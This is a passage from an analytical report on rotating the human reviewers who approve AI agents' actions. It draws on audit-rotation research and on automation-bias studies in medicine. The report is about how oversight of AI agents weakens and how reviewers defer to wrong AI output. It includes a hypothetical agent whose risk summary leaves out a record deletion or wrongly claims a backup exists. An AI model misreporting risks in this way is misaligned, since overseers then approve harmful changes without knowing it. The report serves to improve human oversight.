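Bergan Paulsen's *From the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA)* (2011) reports that 26% of organisations that published fraudulent accounts had changed auditors between their last clean accounts and their last fraudulent ones, compared with 12% of organisations without fraud over the same time. New auditors may miss more fraud, but managers who plan to falsify the accounts also have a reason to get rid of an auditor who knows the business well, and the figures fit either explanation. Studies of compulsory changes try to remove this selection effect.

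However, research described by CPA Practice Advisor (2018) measured how many misstated annual reports an auditor signed before the client corrected them. Auditors who had served three years or less when the misreporting began let it run for a little under a year on average, and longer-serving auditors took longer to catch it. The research covers only errors that were eventually found, so it compares how quickly auditors caught them, not how many they missed altogether. New auditors might well let more errors in and also correct them sooner.

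These studies all follow a change of audit firm, which is a bigger change than most AI rotations would be. When one engineer hands the approval duty to another, the organisation keeps its records and the old reviewer may still work there. Research on staff turnover described by the University at Buffalo (2025) is a closer comparison. It used online job profiles from 20 large American accounting firms between 2010 and 2017, and audit quality was lower where more talent had left. Losing experienced people therefore seems to do some harm even when the firm stays the same, although badly run offices may both drive staff away and produce poor audits.

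### Are failures really three times as likely?

The most quoted figure in this debate is that audits fail three times as often in the first two years with a client. The accounting firm Armanino repeated it in *Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019), crediting only unnamed "studies". The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main association, made the same claim in a letter to the US tax authority while it was arguing against compulsory rotation. Aprio's *AICPA Opposed to Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* quotes the letter.

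Bergan Paulsen traces the claim one step further back, to three bodies that examined American auditing in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s: the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Public Oversight Board. But it names no particular report and gives no sample or definition of failure, so it doesn't lead to data that anyone could check.

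Lawsuits are a likely basis for the number. The AICPA had created the Public Oversight Board to supervise the profession's own quality checks, which included a committee that examined lawsuits alleging faulty audits. But lawsuits are a poor measure of audit failure, as the Board's *In the Public Interest* (1993) shows. Investors often sued within days of bad news, before anyone could have investigated, and audit firms sometimes paid to settle cases in which they may have done nothing wrong. Companies in trouble are also more likely to change auditors and to end up in court. If the number comes from lawsuits, part of the threefold difference would appear even if new auditors were as good as old ones.

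Another early survey has the opposite flaw, because it covers only irregularities that had come to light. Loebbecke and colleagues, whom Geiger and Raghunandan cite, asked 121 audit partners in 1989 about 354 irregularities they knew of, and nearly a quarter had occurred at new clients. That share looks high, since GAO puts the historical rate at which companies changed auditors at nearly 3% a year, but in some of those cases the new auditor may have found what the previous one had overlooked.

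The threefold risk is therefore too poorly documented to use in any calculation about AI approvers, where it would make a large difference. If it reflected competence alone, and experienced auditors missed 10% of serious errors, new ones would miss 30%, so their competence would be 0.70 instead of 0.90. By the break-even rule, rotation would then improve oversight only if the old reviewer's independence had fallen below about 78% of the newcomer's. With no first-year penalty, any loss of independence would justify rotation.

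### Late starts and complicated clients

Having too little time seems to affect first-year audits more than the auditor being new. *Does the Timing of Auditor Changes Affect Audit Quality?* compares first-year audits by when in the financial year the company hired the auditor. Companies that hired before the end of the third quarter had audits no worse than those of companies that kept their old auditor. Companies that hired in the fourth quarter or later were more likely to publish accounts with errors. The harm was greater at companies with more lines of business, where a new auditor has more to learn.

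A late change of auditor may be a sign of trouble, such as a quarrel over the accounts, which could explain some of the errors. The result for complicated companies makes a shortage of time a more believable explanation, though a quarrel at a complicated company may also be harder to sort out. The South African partner who started on 10 October would count as an early appointment by this standard, because the company's third quarter had only just begun. The partner still described the audit as extremely hard, so hiring before the cut-off evidently doesn't make the work easy, even if the finished audit is sound.

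Giving someone AI approval duty on the day they join a team is like appointing an auditor late. On a large codebase, the new reviewer would be approving changes before knowing what those changes might break. Their first decision would also take effect at once, whereas an auditor has a few months between appointment and signature to revisit early judgements.

### When the new auditor does better

Some clients seem to gain from a first-year audit. In *Audit Quality in Initial Audit Engagements*, Partadinata, Carson and colleagues studied 7,385 annual accounts of American companies from late 2004 to 2011, 443 of them from first-year audits. They measured audit quality using the gap between a company's reported profit and the cash it took in. Part of that gap is normal, since customers may pay next year for something they bought this year. The researchers predicted the normal gap from sales,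 property and profitability, and treated the remainder as a sign of how much managers had distorted the figures. A good auditor should keep a large positive remainder out of the accounts.

On average, first-year audits were no different from later ones, but there was a difference among the most stretched accounts. At the 90th percentile, the level only a tenth of accounts exceed, the remainder after allowing for the company's circumstances was lower in first-year audits by 0.85% of the company's assets. The researchers conclude that a new auditor helps most where audit quality is low. However, their method compares the worst accounts among first-year audits with the worst among all the others, rather than following a badly audited company from one auditor to the next.

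The reason for the change mattered more. In 339 cases the company had dismissed its old auditor, and the new auditor's first year was neither better nor worse. In the other 104 the old auditor had resigned, and the most stretched accounts improved by about 1.9% of assets. Only this last result held up when Partadinata and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures and samples.

Their finding also complicates the older research, much of which pools the first three years of an auditor's service. Pooling could hide a careful first year followed by a weaker second and third. Partadinata and colleagues cite work by Deis and Giroux (1996) in which audits were better in the first year than in the second. They also note that Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), a well-known study of short auditor tenure, excluded first-year audits. That study therefore can't show what happens in the first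 year, when the auditor knows least.

Auditors often resign after a dispute over the accounts, so the next auditor has been warned and has good reason to be strict. A reviewer who takes over on a scheduled date gets no such warning unless the organisation provides one, for instance by asking each departing reviewer which of the agent's requests made them uneasy.

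## What happens to audit quality when the change of auditor is forced?

Many of the first-year audits in the previous section took place because a company had dismissed its auditor or the auditor had resigned, usually for a reason. Scheduled rotation replaces reviewers whether or not anything has gone wrong, so auditor changes required by a rule are a closer comparison. These forced changes seem to do less harm than the older research on new auditors implies, at least when one qualified person takes over from another. They also seem to do less good than supporters of rotation hope.

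### Why chosen changes mislead

Troubled companies change auditors more often than sound ones. Companies with poor accounts tend to fall out with their auditors, so their current auditor was often hired recently (Singer and Zhang, 2018, *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*). Auditors also drop their more aggressive clients over time, and companies that want to stretch the rules look for an auditor who will let them (Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*).

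An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose new auditors are exactly as good as old ones. Half of all companies are sound, change auditors every ten years, and have a serious error in 2% of their accounts. The other half are troubled, change auditors every two years, and have a serious error in 10% of their accounts. In any given year, half of the troubled companies but only a tenth of the sound ones have a first-year audit, so five out of six first-year audits are at troubled companies. Serious errors therefore appear in 8.7% of first-year accounts and 4.9% of the others, even though changing auditors has no effect on errors.

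Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, found this kind of selection effect in real data. Companies and auditors that would stay together for a long time differed from the start from those that would soon part, in ways related to the usual measures of audit quality, so the length of the relationship can't have caused those initial differences. When Zhou and colleagues followed each pair over time instead of comparing one pair with another, they found no evidence that quality changed as the relationship went on.

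That result weakens much of the older case against new auditors. It doesn't support the case for rotation either, which depends on audit quality declining the longer an auditor stays with a client.

An organisation could easily make the same mistake with the people who review its AI agents. If managers bring in a new reviewer whenever an agent has caused an incident, newcomers will end up on the riskiest projects and look worse than they are.

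### A new partner every five years

Since the 1970s, American audit firms have rotated the partners who lead audits of public companies, at first under the profession's own rules. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cut the maximum term from seven years to five. The limit applies to the lead partner and to the review partner, a second partner who checks the work. Both must then stay away from the client for five years, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely.

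For a long time nobody outside the firms could study the effects properly, because American audit reports didn't name the partner. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) avoids this problem by using confidential records from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms. The records cover more than 3,300 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014 and include 3,852 changes of lead partner, about 62% of them at the five-year limit. The paper compares each client with itself in different years of a partner's term, which removes lasting differences between clients.

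They used several measures of quality, including the gap between reported profit and cash, PCAOB inspectors' findings, and restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. On almost all of these, quality was unrelated to how long the partner had served. It neither declined towards the end of the term nor jumped when a new partner arrived. The sample was large enough to make this informative. For the gap between profit and cash, the tests could have detected a change as small as 0.07% of a company's assets per year of the term.

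The exception was that companies announced more restatements in the first two years after a rotation, which suggests that new partners found errors their predecessors had let through. But new misstatements were no less likely in those two years, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), which describes the published version of the research. The new partners seem to have been better at finding old mistakes than at preventing new ones, and the job of most AI approvers is to prevent new ones.

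Quality stayed level, but total audit hours and the lead partner's own hours jumped in the first year of a term and then fell. Less experienced partners put in more effort at the start and cut back more sharply in years four and five. At the largest and most complicated clients, the lead partner's hours didn't jump, probably because the successor had already spent time shadowing the outgoing partner. Fees dropped in the first year and recovered later, so the audit firms paid for much of the extra work themselves.

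Gipper and colleagues think the extra effort makes up for what a new partner doesn't yet know. If so, the average is flat because a loss of knowledge and a gain in effort roughly cancel out. Five years may also be too short for partners to grow lax in a market with so many inspectors, investors and lawyers watching. Either way, competence times independence is about the same before and after the change, even with a fully qualified replacement.

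In the same records, about 38% of the partner changes came before the five-year limit. Some had ordinary explanations such as retirement, promotion or a move to another office, and the researchers found no sign of poor audits before these changes. Unexplained departures were more likely after a restatement or a bad inspection. A study that combined these departures with scheduled rotations would partly be measuring the problems that drove the old partner out.

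A smaller study is less reassuring about newcomers. For *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020) searched 1.3 million company filings from 2003 to 2019 for rare mentions of an audit partner leaving because of the five-year limit. They identified 171 forced rotations, including a few from companies' correspondence with the regulator. Comparing the quality of the accounts up to two years before and after each rotation, they found no improvement, and some evidence that material misstatements became more likely just after the change.

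The researchers urge caution, because misstatements are rare and 171 cases is not many. Companies that volunteer such a detail may also be unusual. Still, it makes sense that the increase showed up particularly when the audit firm itself had not served the client for long. Normally the firm's files and the rest of the team can make up for some of what a new partner doesn't know, but a firm that is new to the client has less to offer. An AI reviewer who takes over a young project, where nobody has written much down, would be in a similar position.

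Other American studies disagree, partly because some researchers had to guess when partners changed. In *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* (2017), Sharma, Tanyi and Litt found higher fees and later audit reports just after a rotation, particularly at smaller audit firms and larger clients. Gipper and colleagues, who had the actual dates, found lower fees. They note that Sharma and colleagues assumed every partner served the full five years, as did the researchers in an earlier study that found worse accounts after rotation. If more than a third of changes come early, many of the rotations in those studies probably didn't happen in the year the researchers assumed.

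### Do people work harder when a successor is coming?

Rotation might also improve the work of the person who is about to leave. The best-known evidence comes from China, where audit firms have to tell the Ministry of Finance what each client's profit was before and after the audit, so the difference shows how much the auditor made the company correct. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that these corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's final year, as well as in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from a fresh look.

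The rise in the departing partner's last year probably happened because the partner expected a successor to read the files and didn't want to leave anything embarrassing in them. A fresh look can't explain it, because the partner had known the client for some time. If the prospect of a successor's review did cause the rise, rotation improves scrutiny before the newcomer arrives, with no loss of knowledge.

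Winn (2014), in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, gives several reasons to doubt that this would happen in the United States. Chinese partners signed their reports by name, while American partners at the time did not. Up to 46% of former partners in China later returned to the same client, so it isn't clear how fully they had separated from it. Most importantly, the ministry used the profit figures to choose which audits to inspect. If partners expected inspectors to look hardest at the years around a handover, the prospect of inspection may have led to more of the extra corrections than the successor did.

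Winn tested this with 98 auditors from three American firms, nearly two thirds of them partners. Each played a partner with two current clients and one future client, and had to divide their time among the three. Winn told some participants they would have to leave one of the current clients the following year, and separately varied how likely the PCAOB was to inspect that client's audit.

The auditors who were about to leave spent less time on the client and seem to have moved those hours to their future client. They spent a larger share of their remaining time on documentation and a smaller share on reviewing the accounts. A successor would see the documentation, so they may have been tidying the file at the expense of the audit. The cut in effort more or less disappeared when an inspection was likely. Winn also asked what correction they would demand for a particular error, and the amount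 didn't depend on whether they were leaving. Afterwards, the same auditors said they thought departing partners work slightly harder than usual.

Results from real audits are mixed. South Korea once forced companies to change audit firms after six years, and Winn describes research there that found audit hours fell over the three years before the change. But Korean companies also couldn't dismiss a new auditor for three years, which may have made auditors relax. In the 2003 GAO survey, about 59% of the larger audit firms said they would probably move their most experienced staff to other clients as their term limit approached, and they acknowledged that this would raise the risk of a failed audit. Italy has forced companies to change audit firms since 1975, but *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) found that outgoing firms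 there cut neither effort nor quality, though they charged about 7% more than normal in their final year.

Rotation is therefore not a reliable way to get better work from departing AI reviewers. A successor can embarrass a predecessor only by reading old decisions, and many approvals leave little to read. Approving a permission prompt, for example, may leave only a line in a log that nobody opens, whereas a code review records comments and the reviewer's name. Winn's experiment also suggests that a realistic chance of inspection motivates people more than the prospect of a successor does.

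### Replacing the whole firm

Some governments go further and make companies change their audit firm. The European Union requires listed companies, banks and insurers to do so after ten years. Extensions can raise the limit to 20 years, or 24 if two firms share the audit, according to FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014). The US Congress considered a similar rule in 2002 and asked GAO to study it first. At the time, large American companies had kept the same audit firm for about 22 years on average.

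In GAO's survey, nearly all the larger audit firms expected a first-year audit to cost them over 20% more than a later one. Most of the large companies expected to spend at least another 17% of the first-year fee on choosing the new auditor and helping it settle in. GAO calculated from these answers that a forced change might cost an extra 43% to 128% of a normal year's audit fee. Audit fees were only about 0.04% of operating expenses in the sample of large companies that GAO checked, so the increase would be small relative to their total spending.

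Nearly everyone who answered thought the costs of compulsory rotation would exceed the benefits, so they had some reason to give high estimates. But their forecast for the first year's work was close to what has happened in Italy. Cameran and colleagues found that incoming Italian firms put in 17% more hours than normal in the first year and charged 16% less, then more than made up the discount in later years. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than it was later.

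Cameran and colleagues attribute the improvement to experience with the client, but another study suggests a different cause. Italian companies appoint an audit firm for three years and can renew the appointment twice. Zanella's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* describes research by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta in which auditors insisted on more cautious accounting in the third and last term than in the first two. The researchers attribute the difference to the hope of renewal, which gives auditors a reason to please the client in the first two terms but not in the last.

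In the Italian system, auditors' knowledge of the client and their freedom from pressure to win renewal both increase over time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to audit quality. The distinction matters when setting terms for AI reviewers, because two short renewable terms could be worse than one longer non-renewable term if the team whose agent is under review has a say in whether the reviewer stays on. Both Italian studies compare early years with late years under the same rule, so they show that new firms start out worse but can't show whether Italian audits would be better without rotation.

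Italy added compulsory partner rotation to its compulsory firm rotation in 2006, which allowed the effects of the two to be compared. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, reports that accounts appeared to improve after a change of partner, and that changing the firm as well brought no further benefit. This is more favourable to partner rotation than the American results. However, Pettinicchio warns that a new partner might improve the accounts only because the firm must also change from time to time.

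Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for Europe. Federsel studied key audit matters, the part of an audit report in which the auditor describes the areas that needed the most attention. A new firm brought a fresh look, while new partners may have had less influence because firms hand over work gradually and have standard ways of working. The difference between what auditors choose to write about and what they catch may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a newcomer who learns the job from the outgoing reviewer plausibly also picks up that reviewer's assumptions.

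### What the end of Arthur Andersen showed

The strongest evidence for the value of a fresh look comes from the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced all its clients to find another auditor, whatever the state of their accounts. Singer and Zhang identified former Andersen clients whose misstatements had begun in 2000 or 2001 and were still continuing when they switched. They matched each one with a company whose misstatements had begun in the same quarter but which kept its auditor. The misstatements at the former Andersen clients came to light sooner.

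This supports the main part of their study, the research on slow corrections mentioned in the previous section. They measured the auditor's tenure up to the start of the errors, so the errors couldn't have shortened it. Misstatements lasted about 9% less time under new auditors than under those of medium tenure, and about 6% longer under long-serving ones. Each additional year of service lengthened a misstatement by about 2%, but only over the first ten years.

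Another possible reason the errors at the former Andersen clients surfaced quickly is that Andersen was distrusted by 2002, so a new auditor, a worried board or the regulator would have looked hard at anything the firm had signed. Singer and Zhang couldn't tell who had prompted each correction.

Former Andersen clients also accounted for the low first-year grades in the study by Bell and colleagues. Both findings can be true, because a new firm may quickly spot old errors and still do an incomplete audit itself.

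Gipper and colleagues found a similar pattern in 431 changes of audit firm some years later. New firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's internal controls, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new firms' audits. Most of these changes were voluntary, so troubled clients may explain part of the pattern. But its appearance in both settings suggests that newcomers are best used to re-examine existing work, at least until they know the system well enough to approve new work.

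Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, built a mathematical model of the audit market to predict the effects of compulsory firm rotation in the United States. In the model, companies and audit firms look ahead when they decide whether to stay together. A longer relationship makes the audit cheaper and better, and switching is costly. When Cheynel and Zhou fitted the model to data and simulated a rule that forces companies to switch, misstatements increased and the four largest audit firms lost a significant share of the market.

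A simulation can estimate the effects of a policy that the country has never tried, and it allows for companies changing their behaviour in response. But its prediction depends on long relationships improving audits, and Zhou, Weber and Wen found no such improvement when they followed the same auditor-client pairs over time. If they are right, a forced switch would lower audit quality less than the simulation predicts.

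### Are newcomers more suspicious?

Supporters of rotation usually assume that a new auditor will trust the client less. Bowlin and colleagues tested this in a laboratory, where they avoided the selection effect by randomly assigning people to rotate or stay.

Participants played a game in anonymous pairs over a computer network, one as the auditor and the other as the manager. The manager chose to report conservatively or aggressively and could make true or false claims about that choice. The auditor then chose a cheap or an expensive check. The cheap check was the auditor's best choice if the manager had reported conservatively and the worst if the manager had reported aggressively, so the auditor had to decide how far to believe the manager's claim.

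Whether rotation helped depended on the question the auditors had in mind. When they judged how likely a claim was to be *true*, those who stayed with the same manager became too trusting, and rotation helped. When they judged the risk that it was *false*, those who stayed were properly sceptical and the rotating auditors trusted too much. The researchers argue that people who know their counterpart feel confident enough to find support for whichever possibility they are considering, while newcomers find less support for either.

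The generic game left out everything an auditor needs to know about a business, so it measured trust rather than skill. It still bears directly on AI approvals. Asking a reviewer "Is this command safe to run?" invites them to look for reasons to say yes, and in that case a newcomer might do better. Asking what could go wrong might favour a reviewer who has watched the agent for a year. Bowlin and colleagues conclude that getting auditors to focus on the risk of falsehood may be a cheaper remedy than rotating them. Their results also suggest that an organisation that did both could lose some of the benefit.

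### How far audits resemble AI approvals

Partner rotation resembles a scheduled change of AI reviewer in that the replacement is new to the system but comes from the same organisation as the person who left. For a large software company that moves senior engineers between approval posts, the PCAOB results are probably the best available guide. They suggest that rotation would add some hours of work and change the quality of review very little.

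The comparison with auditors gets weaker as the replacement reviewers get less qualified. Every incoming partner in these studies was an experienced auditor, so we can learn almost nothing from the results about domain novices. Incoming partners also work with a team. Gipper and colleagues found that when a new lead partner arrived together with a new review partner or senior manager, the audit took more hours and the client was more likely to restate its accounts. They interpreted the restatements as a sign of a fresh look. But by their definition, a restatement of that year's accounts also means that the new team missed an error in them. Someone who reviews AI approvals alone has no teammates who could be replaced at the same time, but also has no teammates to learn from.

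Audit terms are also much longer than an AI reviewer's might be. With a five-year term, one audit in five is a first-year audit, and the firm has months to prepare for it. None of this research covers terms of a few weeks or months, under which a reviewer might leave before the extra effort of the first year had produced a benefit.

Audit partners also make far fewer decisions than AI reviewers. A partner signs one opinion per client each year, or five over a full term, while someone approving an agent's commands can make fifty decisions in a single session. Audit quality held up over those five years, which is evidence about familiarity and loyalty but very weak evidence about habituation, because habituation depends on repetition. AI reviewers may well grow lax much faster than partners do.

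Most AI reviewers are also under less scrutiny than American audit partners. An approver whose past decisions nobody checks could lose more independence than an audit partner would, so a replacement would have more to restore. In this respect, the audit evidence may understate the benefit of rotation.

Finally, organisations that use AI agents could choose at random which reviewers to rotate and which to leave in place, then test both groups on the same seeded faults. That way, they wouldn't have to judge their reviewers by errors that come to light later, as most auditing researchers must.

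## Do inexperienced people defer more to a machine that is wrong?

Less experienced people usually follow wrong advice more often than experts do, but experts follow it too, and the gap between the groups varies a lot from one study to the next. This evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have shown the same images and the same bad advice to students, junior doctors and specialists. It is better evidence than the research on auditors, which can't show what happens when a replacement knows little about the subject.

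### How a wrong machine misleads a reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, describes two kinds of error that this bias produces. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person adopts the machine's wrong output without checking it critically.

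Suppose an agent proposes a database change that would delete old customer records, and supplies a summary of the risks. The reviewer makes an error of omission if the summary leaves out the deletion and the reviewer never looks for it. The reviewer makes an error of commission if the summary mentions the deletion and says that a backup exists, and the reviewer approves the change although a log on the same screen shows that the backup failed.

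According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research from aviation, medicine and the military attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention. People were especially likely to skip their own check when they had a lot else to think about. On this account experts are vulnerable too, because their knowledge can't help them notice a failed backup if they never open the log. A newcomer is probably worse off, because working out unfamiliar names and files takes attention that a regular reviewer could spend on checking.

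Commission errors depend more on what the reviewer already believes. A reviewer who thinks the deletion is dangerous has a reason to question the summary, while one with no opinion has only the summary to go on.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players competing in teams with language-model agents. On one type of question, each team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two agents, and then made a final choice. Teams that had no answer, or no confidence in the one they had, adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time, and the agents were right in 73.4% of those cases. Teams whose first answer was right kept it 98% of the time. Adopting an agent's answer makes sense in a quiz, where a blank earns nothing. An approver with no opinion can refuse or ask for more time, but may be just as tempted to adopt the AI's.

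### Radiologists and a pretend AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was a simulation. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

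The table shows their results. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), an announcement by the Radiological Society of North America. The average years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), a report on a radiology news site.

| Group | Readers | Average experience | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Loss |
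|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the advice was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. On the 12 images where it was wrong, a typical inexperienced reader got two or three right, while a very experienced reader got five or six. The inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings, which is consistent with the idea that a weak first judgement makes people defer.

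Only five readers were very experienced, but their scores were fairly close together. A rough calculation from the published spread puts the true gap between them and the inexperienced readers at 13 to 38 points, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 5-point gap between the inexperienced and moderately experienced readers could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports a difference between people with about 15 years of experience and people with three to five, but it can't show that each extra year helps.

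The losses are the difference between the readers' performance with right advice and with wrong advice, so they include the help that a correct suggestion would have given. They don't show how far the readers fell below their unaided performance. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns that the experiment's figures can't be applied directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. After the first 10 suggestions, the simulated AI was wrong 30% of the time. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, which would give its users less reason to stay alert.

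The researchers found that inexperienced readers were significantly more likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which made a case look more worrying than it was. A reviewer of AI approvals who makes that mistake refuses harmless work. The more dangerous mistake in approvals is to believe an agent that makes its work look safer than it is, and inexperience may matter more or less for that mistake.

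### What wrong advice does to a first opinion

A larger Swedish study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students and recorded their diagnoses before they saw any advice. They chose between a normal ear and two kinds of ear problem. Immediately afterwards, they saw the same photographs with diagnoses from an invented AI, which were correct for 18 photographs and wrong for three. The table covers only those three.

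| Clinical experience | Correct alone | Correct with wrong AI advice | Loss | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 points | about 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 points | about 55% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 points | about 52% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 points | about 47% |

The last column comes from an index in the study, which divides the number of right answers people abandoned by the number they kept. The most experienced doctors had an index of 0.9, just below one, which means they gave up nearly half of their right answers. In percentage points, they lost slightly more than the students did. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that incorrect suggestions did not mislead these doctors.

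Some of them might have changed their minds on a second look anyway. But when the AI agreed with a right answer, participants switched to a wrong one only 9% of the time, so this probably explains a small part of the losses. A bigger weakness is that the comparison rests on three photographs, which were harder than the rest. Participants working alone got 41% of them right, compared with 67% of the others. People may give up an answer more readily when the picture is unclear.

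Rosbach and colleagues measured how far advice moves people, whether or not the advice is right. Their 28 participants, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they did so again with a real AI's estimates on the screen. For each image, reliance is the distance the person moved, divided by that distance plus the distance still left between the person's final estimate and the AI's:

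reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Someone who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so their reliance is 0.5. A reliance of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The average was 0.51.

Reliance fell by about 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience. At average levels of confidence, the fitted model predicts reliance of roughly 0.65 for people with under five years of experience and 0.47 for those with over 15. Only two participants had under five years, so the first figure is mostly extrapolation. People who were confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. But people who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence when approving isn't good evidence of independence.

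The same study shows that wrong advice can make experts less accurate even when they use it sparingly. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, so the researchers counted how often the AI's advice moved a participant's estimate across that threshold. In 560 assessments, the advice corrected 29 mistakes and caused 38. The researchers report those 38 as a 7% rate of automation bias. That rate is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the participant was already wrong, so it isn't the chance that a participant gives in to bad advice.

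A ten-second countdown raised average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. It also made the resulting estimates less accurate, though it didn't make harmful changes more frequent. Someone learning a system on a tight schedule might be disadvantaged by both inexperience and lack of time.

### Language models hide the difference

Trials with language models provide little evidence about who resists bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors who treat skin conditions. When a doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases. The paper reports results by experience level only for overall accuracy, which rose at every level. Resistance could be measured in only 48 cases, which is too few for a useful comparison between juniors and specialists.

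Knowing how to use AI isn't enough protection either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT answers available to one of the two groups, and that group scored significantly lower. A newcomer who has taken a course on AI may still lack the medical or technical knowledge to spot a particular error.

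Inexperienced people often gain the most when the advice is good. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, the model's help raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists showed no reliable gain. It is therefore usually reasonable for beginners to rely on the machine.

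When an AI is usually right, overall accuracy makes beginners look safer than they are. Suppose an AI gives correct advice on 95% of images and the mammography results hold. Inexperienced readers would be right about 77% of the time and very experienced ones about 80%. A manager who tracked overall accuracy would see a gap of about 4 points before rounding, but the gap would be 26 points on the images the AI got wrong, which are the reason for having a reviewer.

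### Experts who reject good advice

Resisting bad advice is useful only if the reviewer also accepts good advice. A reviewer who ignored the machine completely would avoid its errors but also miss its correct warnings.

Experts sometimes ignore correct advice, which researchers call under-reliance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Professional forecasters also lost accuracy by discounting advice from algorithms.

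The trivia players showed a milder version of this pattern. They failed to adopt an agent's correct answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. The first rate rose to 64.5% when one of the two agents agreed with the team's wrong answer. More skilled teams weren't better at using the agents. Gor and colleagues found that some strong teams trusted them too little and some weak teams trusted them too much, while teams of middling skill struck the best balance.

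In Hedman and colleagues' study, however, the most experienced doctors corrected themselves about 60% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, compared with about 48% for students. These doctors were also better than the students at resisting bad advice. Experience therefore doesn't have to make people stubborn, and knowing more may help them recognise a good correction.

In AI approvals, the harm from under-reliance depends on the advice. An expert who wrongly disbelieves an agent's assurance that a change is safe delays useful work. But if the expert wrongly dismisses a warning from a monitoring system, the fault gets through, just as it would if a beginner trusted the agent too much.

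### Planted errors that experts let pass

Approvers have to judge the AI's work, not just use it to answer a question. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested something close to this, using an AI that scores teaching videos from one to five on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

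The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these changes were valid errors that a viewer could verify from the video. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They caught 44% of these errors, counting a clear disagreement with the AI's score as a catch, and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors when the score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. They caught excessive praise more often than excessive criticism (51% compared with 40%), which is mildly encouraging for approval work.

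The experts had already watched and scored every video, so they could compare the AI's judgement with their own. On the planted errors they revised only 21% of their scores, and only about a sixth of those revisions, roughly 11 of 312 ratings, moved towards the false score. They rarely followed the AI when it was wrong, but they failed to object more than half the time. In an approval task, each failure to object would have let a fault through, even if the approver privately disagreed.

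The "experts" in this study had at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. The study had no beginners to compare them with, so it can't show how much that experience helped. It does suggest that appointing qualified reviewers won't by itself bring the catch rate close to 100%, even when they have time to check and are reminded to.

### Feeling like an expert

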